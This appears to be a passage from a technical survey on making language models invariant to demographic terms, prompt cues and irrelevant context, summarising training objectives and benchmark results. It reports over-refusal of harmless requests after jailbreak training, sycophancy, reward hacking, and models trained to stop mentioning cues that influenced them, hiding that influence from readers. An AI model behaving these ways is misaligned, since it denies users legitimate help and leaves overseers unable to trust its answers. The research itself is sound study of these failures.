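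But the advantage of the white prompt was 0.331 for answers written for white prompts and only 0.153 for answers written for Black prompts. Half the difference, about 0.09, is a bonus for answers that fit the group in the prompt. For gender, the bonus is about 0.15. Normalizing within each prompt can't remove this bonus, because it is larger for some answers to a prompt than for others. If the reward model ranks a warm answer above a direct list for women and the reverse for men, GRPO trains the language model to follow both rankings, without ever comparing the two prompts.

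### Four ways to connect the prompts

Demir and colleagues tested four objectives that make this comparison:

- Response matching penalizes the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the next-token probabilities under the two prompts, given the same partial answer. It also penalizes harmless differences such as pronouns.
- Reward symmetrization scores each answer under its own prompt and, after swapping the demographic terms, under the other prompt. Training uses the average. An answer that scores 10 and 2 averages 6, so it beats one that scores 5 under both prompts.
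- Reward expectation matching penalizes ½(μ − μ')², where μ and μ' are the average rewards under the two prompts. These averages may differ only because the reward model adds a constant under one prompt.
- Transformed reward expectation matching swaps the terms and compares both sets of answers under the same prompt, so that any such constant cancels.

A fixed set of rules, τ, does the swapping. It decides from the neighbouring words whether "her" becomes "him" or "his", and leaves phrases such as "Black Friday" alone. It does not change names, and it also swaps terms that refer to people other than the user. With y and y' as answers to x and x', the last objective minimizes

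½(E[r(x, y)] − E[r(x, τ(y'))])² + ½(E[r(x', y')] − E[r(x', τ(y))])².

In this invented example, half of the answers to each mortgage question are plain and half rely on a stereotype about the customer's gender. The reward model adds 2 to the reward of every answer to the man's prompt.

| Answers | Reward under the woman's prompt | Reward under the man's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| To the woman, stereotyped | 8 | 6 after swapping |
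| To the woman, plain | 6 | 8 after swapping |
| To the woman, average | 7 | 7 |
| To the man, stereotyped | 4 after swapping | 10 |
| To the man, plain | 6 after swapping | 8 |
| To the man, average | 5 | 9 |

Reward expectation matching compares 7 with 9, and the gap comes entirely from the added constant. If every answer were plain, there would still be a gap, between 6 and 8. The transformed version compares 7 with 5 under the woman's prompt and 9 with 7 under the man's. Both gaps are 2, so the loss is ½ × 4 + ½ × 4 = 4. This loss would be zero if every answer were plain.

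The gaps then adjust each answer's reward. If an answer to the woman scores r under her prompt and r^τ after swapping, the adjustment is α[−2(r − 7) + 2(r^τ − 7)], ignoring a small correction for the answer's own effect on the averages. The bracketed term is −4 for the stereotyped answer and +4 for the plain one. With α = 0.1, the weight Demir and colleagues chose, the stereotyped answer's normalized reward falls from 1 to 0.6 and the plain answer's rises from −1 to −0.6. The stereotyped answer still has the higher reward, so the objective slows the drift towards stereotypes but does not stop it.

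### What the training changed

Demir and colleagues' dataset has 2,582 pairs. Demographics are irrelevant in 1,737 of them, such as requests for cooking instructions, and matter in 379, such as requests for notable female or male filmmakers. In the other 466, such as requests for advice before a blind date, it is acceptable for the answer either to take demographics into account or to ignore them.

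Demir and colleagues started from a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that they had fine-tuned on prompts without demographic information. It was nearly invariant but not very helpful. They trained it with GRPO on the irrelevant pairs only, with and without the four objectives. Three language models then judged the answers on whether the advice would still hold if the demographic group were swapped, whether the answer assumed the same ability, whether the tone was neutral, and whether it avoided needless comments about the group.

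Ordinary GRPO raised the reward but led to the lowest judge scores on all four criteria. It also led to the largest gap on DiscrimEval's yes-or-no decisions and the lowest accuracy on Difference Awareness questions that call for equal treatment. When asked how to help a Black grandmother choose a Medicare plan, the model recommended "culturally competent" support, but it did not do so for a white grandmother. The same training seemed to do no harm on BBQ, a multiple-choice test of stereotypes.

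Models trained with the four objectives earned about the same reward on new prompts as models trained with ordinary GRPO, and the transformed version got the best judge scores. Response matching did well on the forced-choice benchmarks but much worse on open-ended answers. A model trained with it advised a Black user to turn to Black-led financial institutions for help with saving, but gave a white user generic advice. The average divergence between next-token probabilities for this pair was only 0.005. A handful of completely different predictions in a 500-token answer could produce that average, and a few different words can change the rest of the answer.

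The judge scores are limited evidence of invariance because each judge saw one answer and imagined the demographic swap. A model that recommended fixed rates to women and variable rates to men could therefore score well. The judges also agreed only modestly beyond chance (weighted kappa of 0.26 to 0.39). DiscrimEval compares the two versions, and there every objective only slowed the growth of the gap between them. Reward expectation matching ended with a gap far larger than the starting model's.

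These objectives are training heuristics. The tests estimate the improvement on particular prompts, and even a statistical bound on the failure rate would reflect the judges' mistakes.

### Pairs that call for different answers

Training for invariance could also teach a model to ignore demographics when they matter. To test this, Demir and colleagues trained on a mix of pairs where demographics were relevant and pairs where they were not. They applied symmetrization or the transformed objective only to the pairs where demographics were irrelevant. They used the ordinary reward for the others, because there is no single correct way for two answers to differ.

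On pairs where demographics matter, judge scores fell under ordinary GRPO but stayed close to the starting model's under both objectives. All the models used relevant demographic information about equally well. This is good evidence that the objectives did not make the free-text answers generic.

The multiple-choice results were worse. On Difference Awareness questions that require different treatment, the transformed objective was less accurate than ordinary GRPO. The DiscrimEval gap reached the same level with or without either objective. After training on the mixture, the judges therefore still preferred the new objectives, but those objectives no longer had an advantage on yes-or-no decisions.

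### Making the reward model invariant

The bonus for tailored answers comes from the reward model, so a developer could try to remove it there. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, add the MMD penalty of Veitch and colleagues to reward-model training. To reduce length bias, they sort answers into bins by length and penalize differences between the bins' distributions. They report less bias towards length, flattery and other spurious attributes, but acknowledge that the independence they enforce is necessary but not sufficient for invariance.

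Independence from length may also be the wrong target if the kind of question affects both the length and quality of answers, as product type affected both sentiment and votes in the book and clothing reviews. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) reports that average reward barely changed across length bins, with a standard deviation of 0.03. But the bins contain different answers, so this doesn't show how lengthening one answer would change its reward, which is the effect double rewriting is meant to estimate.

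Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, use augmented data instead. Their method, Crome, does not require a list of spurious attributes:

1. A language model lists the qualities that make an answer to a question good, such as accuracy.
2. It rewrites answers to improve or worsen one quality, and the reward model trains to prefer the better version.
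3. The researchers pair two answers with an unrelated question and label them a tie, since neither answers it.

For a tie, the loss is −½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)], where Δ is the difference between the two rewards and σ is the logistic function. It is lowest, at 0.69, when the rewards are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. The tied answers differ in length and style, so training pushes the reward model to ignore those differences, but only for off-topic answers. A reward model could give every off-topic answer the same score and still score longer on-topic answers above shorter ones.

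Srivastava and colleagues tested Crome on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model ranks the better of two answers higher. A nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model was 81.2% accurate after ordinary training, 82.5% with an earlier augmentation method and 87.8% with Crome. Most of the gain over the earlier method came from safety questions. With another version of the same reward model, Crome was 3.3 points less accurate than the earlier method on difficult chat questions.

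A second benchmark, reWordBench, applies changes that should preserve the ranking, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text. Crome beat the other methods on 21 of 23 kinds of change, but its accuracy was 19.8% lower than on RewardBench, compared with a 21.5% drop for the earlier method. Crome's higher score on reworded answers therefore comes mostly from better overall ranking and only slightly from less sensitivity to rewording.

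Srivastava and colleagues also prove that, in an idealized model, training on such rewrites recovers the true effect of each quality with an error that grows only slowly with the number of spurious attributes. The proof assumes that the counterfactual rewrites are perfect and that changing a quality never changes a spurious attribute. In practice, the second assumption fails whenever making an answer clearer also makes it longer. The theorem gives a reason the method might work, but it does not guarantee anything about a trained reward model.

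### Copying the answer to a clean prompt

Consistency training uses the model's own behaviour on a clean prompt as the target for its behaviour on a version with an added cue, such as "I like answer A", so it needs no reward model. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compares two forms. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) samples an answer to the clean prompt and trains the model to give the same answer to the altered prompt. Activation consistency training (ACT) trains the model's internal activations on the altered prompt to match those on the clean one, over the text that both prompts end with.

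The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Flash in percent. Irpan and colleagues trained separate models for sycophancy (agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion) and for jailbreaks.

| Training | Avoided the user's wrong answer | Successful jailbreaks | Answered harmless requests that look harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0 | 67.8 | 98.1 |
| ACT | 86.7 | 52.2 | 95.2 |
| BCT | 89.2 | 2.9 | 73.1 |

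BCT nearly eliminated these jailbreaks but also made the model refuse about a quarter of the harmless requests. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless requests to the training data would reduce these refusals. Both methods reduced sycophancy more in a weaker model, Gemma 3 27B, which avoided the wrong answer 67.8% of the time before training and about 80% after either method.

The approach assumes that a clean prompt exists and that the model handles it well. No prompt is clean with respect to dialect, for example, since every prompt is written in some dialect. The model may also handle a clean prompt badly. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, applied seven consistency methods, including BCT and ACT, to 108 models that they had deliberately trained to misbehave. The methods usually reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is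 scored), but they reduced sycophancy in only 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method. Irpan and colleagues had avoided such problems by keeping only prompts that the original model handled safely.

BCT also trains the model to copy more than the behaviour the developer cares about. Answers to clean prompts never mention the cue, so the model learns not to mention it either. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained this way mentioned the cue much less often, even when it had changed their answer. This makes the cue's influence harder for a human reader to notice.

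Their alternative, rate matching, in effect replaces H with one yes-or-no property, such as whether the answer follows the user's suggestion. Suppose a model follows the suggestion in 40% of its answers when the prompt contains one, and picks the same option 5% of the time without the suggestion. The training reward is −(0.40 − 0.05)(T − 0.40), where T is 1 if the answer follows the suggestion and 0 if it doesn't. An answer that follows the suggestion gets −0.21 and one that doesn't gets +0.14, whether or not it mentions the suggestion.

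Imran and colleagues trained two models on one kind of cue and tested them on five others. Rate matching and BCT reduced the influence of the new cues about equally in Llama 3.1 8B, but only rate matching reduced it on average in GPT OSS 20B. Rate matching did not make either model less likely to mention the new cues, although GPT OSS 20B mentioned the training cue less often.

They measured influence by sampling one answer with the cue and one without, and counting switches towards the suggested option. This count includes switches that happen by chance. A model that picks the suggested option half the time under both prompts satisfies Demir and colleagues' definition of this property, but would appear to switch towards the cue on 25% of questions. Training that only made the model's answers less random could therefore lower the measured influence. Sampling many answers to each test prompt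 and comparing the rates, as the method already does in training, would avoid this problem.

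## Distraction by irrelevant context

Language models change their answers in response to cues about the question, such as "I like answer A", and also in response to text that has nothing to do with the question. This matters in practice because prompts often include search results, earlier conversation or long files.

### What counts as irrelevant

Let q be a question and c the context supplied with it. A passage d is irrelevant to q given c if inserting d leaves the correct answer unchanged. A model is invariant to irrelevant context if inserting such a passage also leaves the model's own distribution over answers unchanged:

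p(a | q, c, d) = p(a | q, c) for every answer a and every irrelevant d.

An evaluator can test whether d changes a model's output by running the model with and without it, but someone has to judge whether d is irrelevant, and that depends on c. "Tom is 12" doesn't matter to a question about Jessica's age if the problem gives her year of birth, but it does if the problem says only that she is twice as old as Tom.

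The definition suits self-contained problems, whose text determines the answer, but it is too broad for factual questions. "Germany's capital city is Berlin" does not change the correct answer to a question about Germany's capital, but an unsure model should become more confident after reading it. For factual questions, d must also carry no evidence about the answer. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, call text that carries no such evidence non-evidential. Passages that assert a wrong answer are a separate problem, because the model has to decide what to trust.

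In a swap of identity terms, the attribute takes values from a list. With irrelevant context, the attribute is which passage, if any, someone has inserted. The evaluator can get the counterfactual text by deleting the passage, but nobody can list all the possible passages, which can be of any length and on any subject. There is therefore no obvious counterpart to the certificate for 50 identity terms, and a measured failure rate depends on which passages the evaluator tried.

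### Arithmetic problems with an extra sentence

*Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen et al., 2023) introduced GSM-IC, the first widely used test of this kind. The researchers took 100 school arithmetic problems from an existing set, GSM8K, and inserted one sentence before the question in each. One problem asks for Jessica's current age, given that she is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years. The added sentence compares the ages of Jessica and Claire's father twenty years ago, which doesn't affect the answer of 24.

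Templates generated the sentences, varying three factors:

- Topic: the sentence was about the same subject as the problem or a different one, such as someone's shoe size.
- Names: it mentioned a relative or neighbour of a character in the problem, or an unrelated person.
- Numbers: its number was within a factor of ten of a number in the problem or its solution, or was not.

This gave 58,052 problems, and they tested 4,000 of them on two OpenAI models of the time. The table shows results for one of the models, code-davinci-002, in percent. Chain-of-thought prompting shows the model an example solved step by step, and least-to-most prompting has it break the problem into smaller questions.

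| Prompt | Correct, original problems | Correct, extra sentence | Problems solved with every extra sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 95.0 | 72.4 | 6 |
| With an instruction to ignore irrelevant information | – | 77.8 | 15 |
| With an extra sentence in the solved example | – | 76.8 | 14 |
| With a majority vote over 20 answers | 96.0 | 88.1 | 30 |
| Least to most | 94.0 | 77.5 | 18 |
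| Least to most, with a majority vote | 99.0 | 93.4 | 45 |

Irrelevant sentences lowered accuracy most when they were on the same topic as the problem. With chain-of-thought prompting, accuracy was 63.1% when the added sentence was on the same topic and 80.7% when it was on another topic. Whether the number in the added sentence was in a similar range to the problem's numbers mattered less. In a problem about how much Maria spends on soap in a year, the added sentence said that her neighbour buys shampoo every 10 months. With least-to-most prompting, the model used the 10 and answered $960 instead of $48. With chain-of-thought prompting, it answered $96, which was also wrong but did not use the 10.

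The last column is a worst-case measure, so it depends on how many sentences the evaluator tries, which averaged 40 per problem in this sample. The best method failed on 6.6% of attempts. If those failures were independent, it would have passed all 40 attempts on only about 7% of problems. It actually passed every attempt on 45%, which shows that failures cluster in certain problems. Trying more sentences could lower the 45% figure but not raise it.

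The drop from 95% also probably overstates the harm of the extra sentence. Shi and colleagues kept 100 problems, all of which at least one prompting method had solved. Chain-of-thought prompting solved only about 60% of the wider set, so some of the 100 were probably solved by luck, and any harmless rewording could have made the model fail on them. Testing paraphrases of the same problems would have shown how many.

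Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, made the added text harder to dismiss. Their GSM-NoOp problems contain a clause that looks relevant but requires no operation. In an invented example, a baker sells 12 loaves on Monday and 9 on Tuesday, "three of them baked the day before", and the question is how many loaves were sold in total. Accuracy fell by up to 65%. Putting solved examples with similar clauses in the prompt did not fix the problem, although solved examples had helped somewhat on GSM-IC.

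Mirzadeh and colleagues take this as evidence that the models match patterns from training, where problems contained only the information needed to solve them, instead of reasoning logically. The inference is weak because people can be distracted too: Shi and colleagues cite psychological studies in which irrelevant information lowered the accuracy of children and some adults. A reader may also reasonably assume that the clause was meant to matter, in which case it is debatable whether the correct answer stayed the same.

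*How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) avoids that dispute by building each problem from a graph of quantities and adding quantities that the answer does not depend on. The added quantities still affected both the steps models chose and their arithmetic. Other tests change more than the relevance of the context. In *Context Is Not Comprehension*, Pan and Williams (2025) embedded calculations in a 10,000-token story, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 100% to 55.3%, but the story also left out the intermediate results.

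### Flips that cancel

GSM-IC began with problems that models mostly solved, so nearly all the changes it could detect were from right answers to wrong ones. On ordinary questions, irrelevant text can also turn wrong answers into right ones.

| | Right with the passage | Wrong with the passage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without it | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Wrong without it | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

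Accuracy is 80% in both conditions, but 20 of the 100 answers changed between right and wrong. Ten became right and ten became wrong, so these flips cancel out when we compare accuracy. From the two accuracy figures alone, we could conclude only that between 0 and 40 answers flipped. Some of the 10 answers that stayed wrong may also have changed, from one wrong answer to another.

If the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, the table proves 20 violations of invariance. If it samples its answers, an invariant model could produce the same table by chance, for example by always getting 60 of the questions right and getting each of the other 40 right half the time. The evaluator then has to ask each question many times, as with Imran and colleagues' cues.

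### Meaningless words and large shifts

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, did this with eight models and up to 500 questions from each of four benchmarks. Their irrelevant passages were about 10,000 tokens long and made of pseudo-words, random strings of three to eight letters that can hardly contain evidence about the questions. For each question, they sampled 20 answers without a passage and 20 with a passage in front, two for each of ten passages.

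For question i, let Δ_i be the share of correct answers with the passages minus the share without them. The mean of Δ_i is the usual change in accuracy. Zhang and colleagues add two measures:

- Instability is the mean of |Δ_i|, which counts gains and losses alike.
- Worst-tail degradation is the average loss among the 10% of questions that got worst.

Both are above zero even for an invariant model, because sampled answers vary. On a question that a model gets right half the time, two sets of 20 answers to the same prompt differ in accuracy by about 12.5 percentage points on average. Zhang and colleagues estimated this noise by resampling the answers given without a passage, then subtracted it. The table shows results in percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, with the models' reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting.

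| Model | Accuracy without passage | Change in accuracy | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 67.9 | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.4 | −0.6 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
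| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7 | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |

GPT-4.1's overall accuracy did not change, but it fell by about 20 points on the worst-affected tenth of questions. Noise is unlikely to explain this drop. Zhang and colleagues also picked the worst questions using half of the samples and measured the loss on the other half, which gave slightly higher figures, such as 23.5 points for GPT-4.1. Subtracting the noise tends to understate instability, since random variation adds less to large changes than to small ones.

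Instability can itself hide flips, because gains from some of the ten passages can cancel losses from others when Δ_i averages over them. Two answers per passage are too few to detect this.

It was hard to predict which questions would be affected. Each model's changes were fairly repeatable, but the average correlation between different models' changes on MMLU-Pro was 0.00. A model's uncertainty about a question modestly predicted the size of the change in its accuracy, but not the direction. Passing a test with one kind of passage is also weak evidence of robustness to others. Even 10 tokens of pseudo-words caused some instability in GPT-5.4, but the resulting changes had a correlation of only 0.08 with those caused by 10,000 tokens. Random web pages and unrelated earlier questions had similar effects to pseudo-words, though partly on different questions.

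The figures in the table come from an unfavourable setting. A low level of reasoning sharply reduced both measures for GPT-5.4 and raised its accuracy to 87.9%. Further increases in reasoning did not steadily reduce the worst-case losses, and performance on some questions still fell sharply. Training can also worsen the problem. On a related benchmark, the worst-tail degradation of Google's Gemma 4 12B rose from 24.5 points before its final training stages to 40.7 after them, although its accuracy rose by 20 points.

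### Shorter reasoning

If reasoning protects a model, irrelevant text could do harm by making the model reason less. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave five models 400 Olympiad mathematics problems, either alone or after a long extract from Shakespeare's plays.

| Model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy after Shakespeare | Reasoning tokens alone | Reasoning tokens after Shakespeare |
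|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 9,240 | 6,252 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | 80.3% | 23,090 | 19,879 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 29,615 | 23,380 |

The model mostly cut reasoning that came after it had found an answer. On easier problems, Qwen3-32B reached its first candidate answer 12.4% sooner when the extract was present, and its reasoning after that point was 36.1% shorter because it checked its answers less.

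The irrelevant text may have led to different reasoning that needed less checking. To test this, Rodionov and colleagues took reasoning that Qwen3-32B had written with irrelevant text present, removed the last 64 tokens, and had the model continue from there with different amounts of irrelevant text in the prompt. The model finished its reasoning within 64 tokens in 21% of cases with no irrelevant text, 26% with 128 tokens of it, and 46% with 16,000. Since the earlier reasoning was identical, the prompt alone caused the difference. The word "wait", which often introduces a second check, appeared in 11% of continuations without irrelevant text and 5% with 16,000 tokens of it.

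The written reasoning did not show this influence. It either omitted the extract or briefly described it as irrelevant. A model can therefore correctly identify a passage as irrelevant and still not be invariant to it.

Irrelevant context can shorten a model's reasoning with little loss of accuracy. On graduate-level science questions, Gemini 3 Flash Preview used 74% fewer reasoning tokens when an unrelated problem came earlier in the conversation, but its accuracy fell only from 89.6% to 88.7%. The amount of shortening varies by model and task. In Zhang and colleagues' tests with pseudo-words, GPT-5.5 at high effort used almost as many reasoning tokens with them (516) as without them (522).

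### How irrelevant text weakens the right answer

Kukreja and colleagues looked inside GPT-2 XL and small open models of about seven billion parameters. They measured the logit of the correct next token, which is its score before the model converts scores into probabilities. The table shows how adding a sentence before the prompt "The capital of Germany is" changed the logit of "Berlin".

| Sentence in front | Change in logit |
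|---|---|
| Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 |
| The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
| Calculator. | −0.2 |
| Computers are useful. | −1.1 |
| Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | −2.3 |

If "Berlin" had a probability of 90%, a fall of 1.1 in its score would reduce that probability to about 75%, assuming the other tokens' scores stayed the same. Text can also help without containing the answer, as the sentence about France does, probably by demonstrating the task.

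Copying doesn't fully explain the distraction. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) reports that tokens in the context become more likely to appear in the output, even when they are random. Their probabilities can rise by a factor of 10 to 100, but they usually start between 0.001% and 0.1%, so these tokens seldom become the answer. Copying also doesn't explain why the logit of "Berlin" falls.

Kukreja and colleagues traced part of that fall to a small set of attention heads, whose output is a weighted average of information from earlier tokens. They split each head's output into P, the part from the irrelevant sentence about computers, and U, the part from everything else. P raised the scores of words such as "computers" but had almost no direct effect on "Berlin". The support for "Berlin" fell because U shrank, as some of the attention that had gone to the question went to the irrelevant sentence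 instead.

To test whether these heads matter, the researchers stopped about ten of them, roughly 1% of each model's total, from attending to the context. If a head gives 20% of its attention to the irrelevant sentence, blocking that attention removes P and multiplies U by 1/0.8 = 1.25. Blocking the heads recovered an average of 57% of the accuracy lost to distraction on four tasks, including 58.5% on GSM-IC. Replacing the model's entire internal state at the last token with its state from a run without the distraction recovered 97.6%, which shows that most of the damage passes through that point. An evaluator can only make this replacement after deciding which text is irrelevant and removing it.

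This account may not apply to the larger models that Zhang and colleagues tested. It explains weaker support for correct answers, but pseudo-words also improved some answers.

### Does attention guarantee distraction?

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, claim that attention "guarantees susceptibility to irrelevant or misleading context". Each attention weight is proportional to the exponential of a score, which is never zero, so every inserted token gets some weight and takes it from the others. They also write the model's answer distribution as a weighted average of the distributions it would give after reading each passage alone:

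P(y | q, D) = Σ_i α_i P(y | q, d_i),

where D is the set of passages and α_i is the attention to passage d_i.

This formula is a simplification, since a transformer does not produce a separate answer for each passage and then average them. Even if the formula held, it would not imply distraction. If a model gives Berlin a high probability of being the capital, and its distribution over answers is the same after any irrelevant passage, averaging over passages leaves that distribution unchanged.

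A model can give irrelevant text a positive attention weight without changing its most likely answer. Suppose a model has one attention head and two possible answers. Without irrelevant text, the head attends only to the relevant token and puts "Berlin" 3 logits ahead, which gives it a probability of 95.3%. If irrelevant text then receives 10% of the attention and adds nothing to either logit, the lead falls to 2.7 and the probability to 93.7%, so "Berlin" is still the most likely answer.

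Adding a layer that computes 2 − ReLU(2 − x) caps the lead at 2. Leads of 3 and 2.7 then both become 2, and the probability is 88.1% in both cases. The resulting model gives the irrelevant text positive weight but is exactly invariant to it, so the guarantee does not hold for attention in general. Kukreja and colleagues' measurements also show that direct attention is a poor measure of harm. Blocking all attention from the last token to the irrelevant text in the middle layers raised the correct answer's logit by at most 0.17, while restoring those layers' original outputs recovered 41% to 90% of the loss.

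The cap only protects the model while irrelevant text takes at most a third of the attention, since 3 × (1 − 1/3) = 2. If the relevant token scores 5 higher than each of n irrelevant tokens, the irrelevant tokens take n/(e⁵ + n) of the attention, which exceeds a third once n reaches 75. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) makes the general point that when many irrelevant tokens score almost as high as the relevant one, the relevant token's lead must grow with the length of the context.

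*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) proves that no fixed lead can protect a model against an unlimited number of distracting tokens. The theorem assumes that accuracy is low whenever attention to the decisive evidence falls below some threshold. This assumption links attention to answers, which Mohsin and colleagues' argument does not do, but researchers would have to test it for each model. Real context windows are finite, though, and in the example with the cap, a lead of about 14.5 would be enough for a million irrelevant tokens, because the required lead grows only logarithmically with their number.

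## Ignoring irrelevant context while using relevant context

Whether a model should ignore part of a text can depend on the question. Given "Ana buys 12 pears; 5 are bruised," a model should ignore the second clause when asked how many pears Ana bought (12), but use it when asked how many of her pears are sound (7).

### Why relevance depends on the question

Suppose a developer required invariance to the clause about bruising for every question. The number of bruised pears could be anything from 0 to 12, which gives 13 versions of the text. An invariant model has the same distribution over answers for all 13, but the number of sound pears differs in each. The probabilities it gives to the 13 correct answers can't add up to more than 1, so its average accuracy on the question about sound pears is at most 1/13, or about 8%.

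The developer therefore needs to identify the irrelevant passages separately for each question and context, and should require invariance only to those passages. A single list of identity terms was enough for masking all comments, but no filter can safely delete irrelevant sentences before it has the question.

Whether a passage is relevant depends on the rest of the text as well as the question, so checking passages one at a time is not enough to find the relevant ones. Suppose the question is how many pears Ben has, and the text mentions only Ana. Adding either "Ben has as many pears as Carla" or "Carla has 4 pears" alone leaves the question unanswerable, but adding both makes the answer 4.

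Any certificate of invariance to irrelevant context would have the same problem. It could prove that the model's output is the same for every passage in a stated set, but not that the set contains only irrelevant passages. If someone wrongly put "5 are bruised" in the set for the question about sound pears, the proof would still be valid, but it would guarantee that the model ignores information needed to answer the question.

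### Faithfulness and knowledge conflicts

The text about Ana contains everything a model needs, but a model can also answer factual questions from what it learned in training. A knowledge conflict occurs when the supplied text supports a different answer from the learned one. *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models* (Zhou et al., 2023) gives an example in which the text says that Elon Musk is the CEO of Twitter, but GPT-3.5 answers "Jack Dorsey", who held the job when its training data ended. A model uses context faithfully if it answers according to the relevant text even when the text contradicts what it learned, so a faithful answer can be false if the text is wrong.

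Researchers disagree about what a model should do when the supplied text is irrelevant to the question. Zhou and colleagues give a model the sentence that Bill Gates was born in Seattle and ask whether he founded Microsoft. They count "I don't know" as the right answer, because the sentence doesn't answer the question. A model that answers "yes" with and without the sentence is invariant to it but fails this test. Yoran and colleagues would accept "yes", because they require only that irrelevant text not hurt the model's performance.

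The right answer depends on whether the user wants the model to rely on the context alone. *When Context Misleads* (2026) therefore tests each question and context under two instructions. The first is to answer strictly from the context, and the second is to treat the context as possibly misleading and give the factually correct answer.

*In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested a model that was told to answer only from the context. Given three true but off-topic passages, the model declined to answer in all 147 runs. With no context and a different instruction, it was right 83.7% of the time. The refusals follow the instruction, so they are not evidence that the passages distracted it. But a developer who expected the model to fall back on its own knowledge when a search failed would consider them a poor result.

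### Pushing models towards the context

Zhou and colleagues tried to make models more faithful to the text by changing the prompt. In their most effective wording, they presented the text as a narrator's statement ("Bob said...") and asked for the answer "in Bob's opinion". They also added solved examples whose texts contained false facts, so that the correct answers could come only from the text.

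They tested this on questions that GPT-3.5 could answer from memory, after replacing the correct answer in each supporting document with another name. They measured the memorization ratio, p_o/(p_o + p_s), where p_o is how often the model gives the original answer and p_s is how often it gives the substitute. With a plain prompt, p_o was 32.1% and p_s was 59.0%, for a ratio of 35.2%. The new wording and examples reduced the ratio to 3.0%. Adding solved examples with true facts to the plain prompt raised it to 53.3%, perhaps because a model can answer such examples without using the text.

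They also tested retrieved documents that did not contain the answer, where the correct choice was "I don't know". Without solved examples, the new wording raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on these from 30.6% to 87.8%, and the model still answered every answerable question correctly. For Llama 2 7B with solved examples in the prompt, the wording raised accuracy on unanswerable questions from 69.4% to 91.8% but lowered it on answerable ones from 56.5% to 43.5%. These tests cover both relevant and irrelevant text, but they do not measure invariance, because the model is supposed to respond to irrelevant text by switching to "I don't know".

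Another method, context-aware decoding, changes how the model picks each token. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, run the model with and without the context and combine the two scores for each token:

adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with context − α × score without context.

Suppose the question is how many World Cups Argentina has won, and an up-to-date text lists three. In this example, with invented scores, "two" scores 5 with or without the text, while "three" scores 2 without it and 4.5 with it. Ordinary decoding still picks "two". With α = 1, "two" stays at 5 and "three" gets 2 × 4.5 − 2 = 7, so decoding picks the correct answer.

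The same formula can be written as the score without context plus (1 + α) times the change that the context causes, so it amplifies the change whether or not the context is relevant. Kukreja and colleagues found that the score of "Berlin" fell by 1.1 after "Computers are useful". With α = 1, the formula would double that fall to 2.2, and a probability of 90% would drop to about 50% instead of 75%. Shi and colleagues note that their method has no effect when the context leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, but this happens only if the model is already invariant to that context.

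Their tests did not expose this risk because none used an irrelevant document. LLaMA 30B's accuracy rose from 9.6% to 37.7% on documents with substituted answers and from 23.8% to 34.0% on the original documents.

*No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026) found that context-aware decoding relied too heavily on distracting passages. Without context, a model correctly answered that the US normalized relations with China on 1 January 1979. When given a passage that mentioned a 1978 announcement, it answered 1978 with both ordinary and context-aware decoding.

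One remedy is a gate that works token by token. If the model's probabilities with and without the passage are similar and the model is confident without it, the gate uses the token chosen without the passage. Otherwise it normally uses the passage. The gate improved on all three versions of context-aware decoding tested. But it measures how much a passage changes the model's probabilities, not whether the passage is relevant, and a distracting passage may change them as much as a useful one. In one sample of 100 questions with distracting passages, Llama 3.1 8B scored 50% without the passages, 29% with them and 31% with the gate.

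### Training on good and bad search results

In *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023) start from the requirement that a retrieved passage should improve performance if it is relevant and not harm it if it isn't. They trained Llama 2 13B on questions accompanied, with equal probability, by the top Google result, a low-ranked result or a passage retrieved for a different question. For simple factual questions, 1,000 training questions were enough to meet the requirement.

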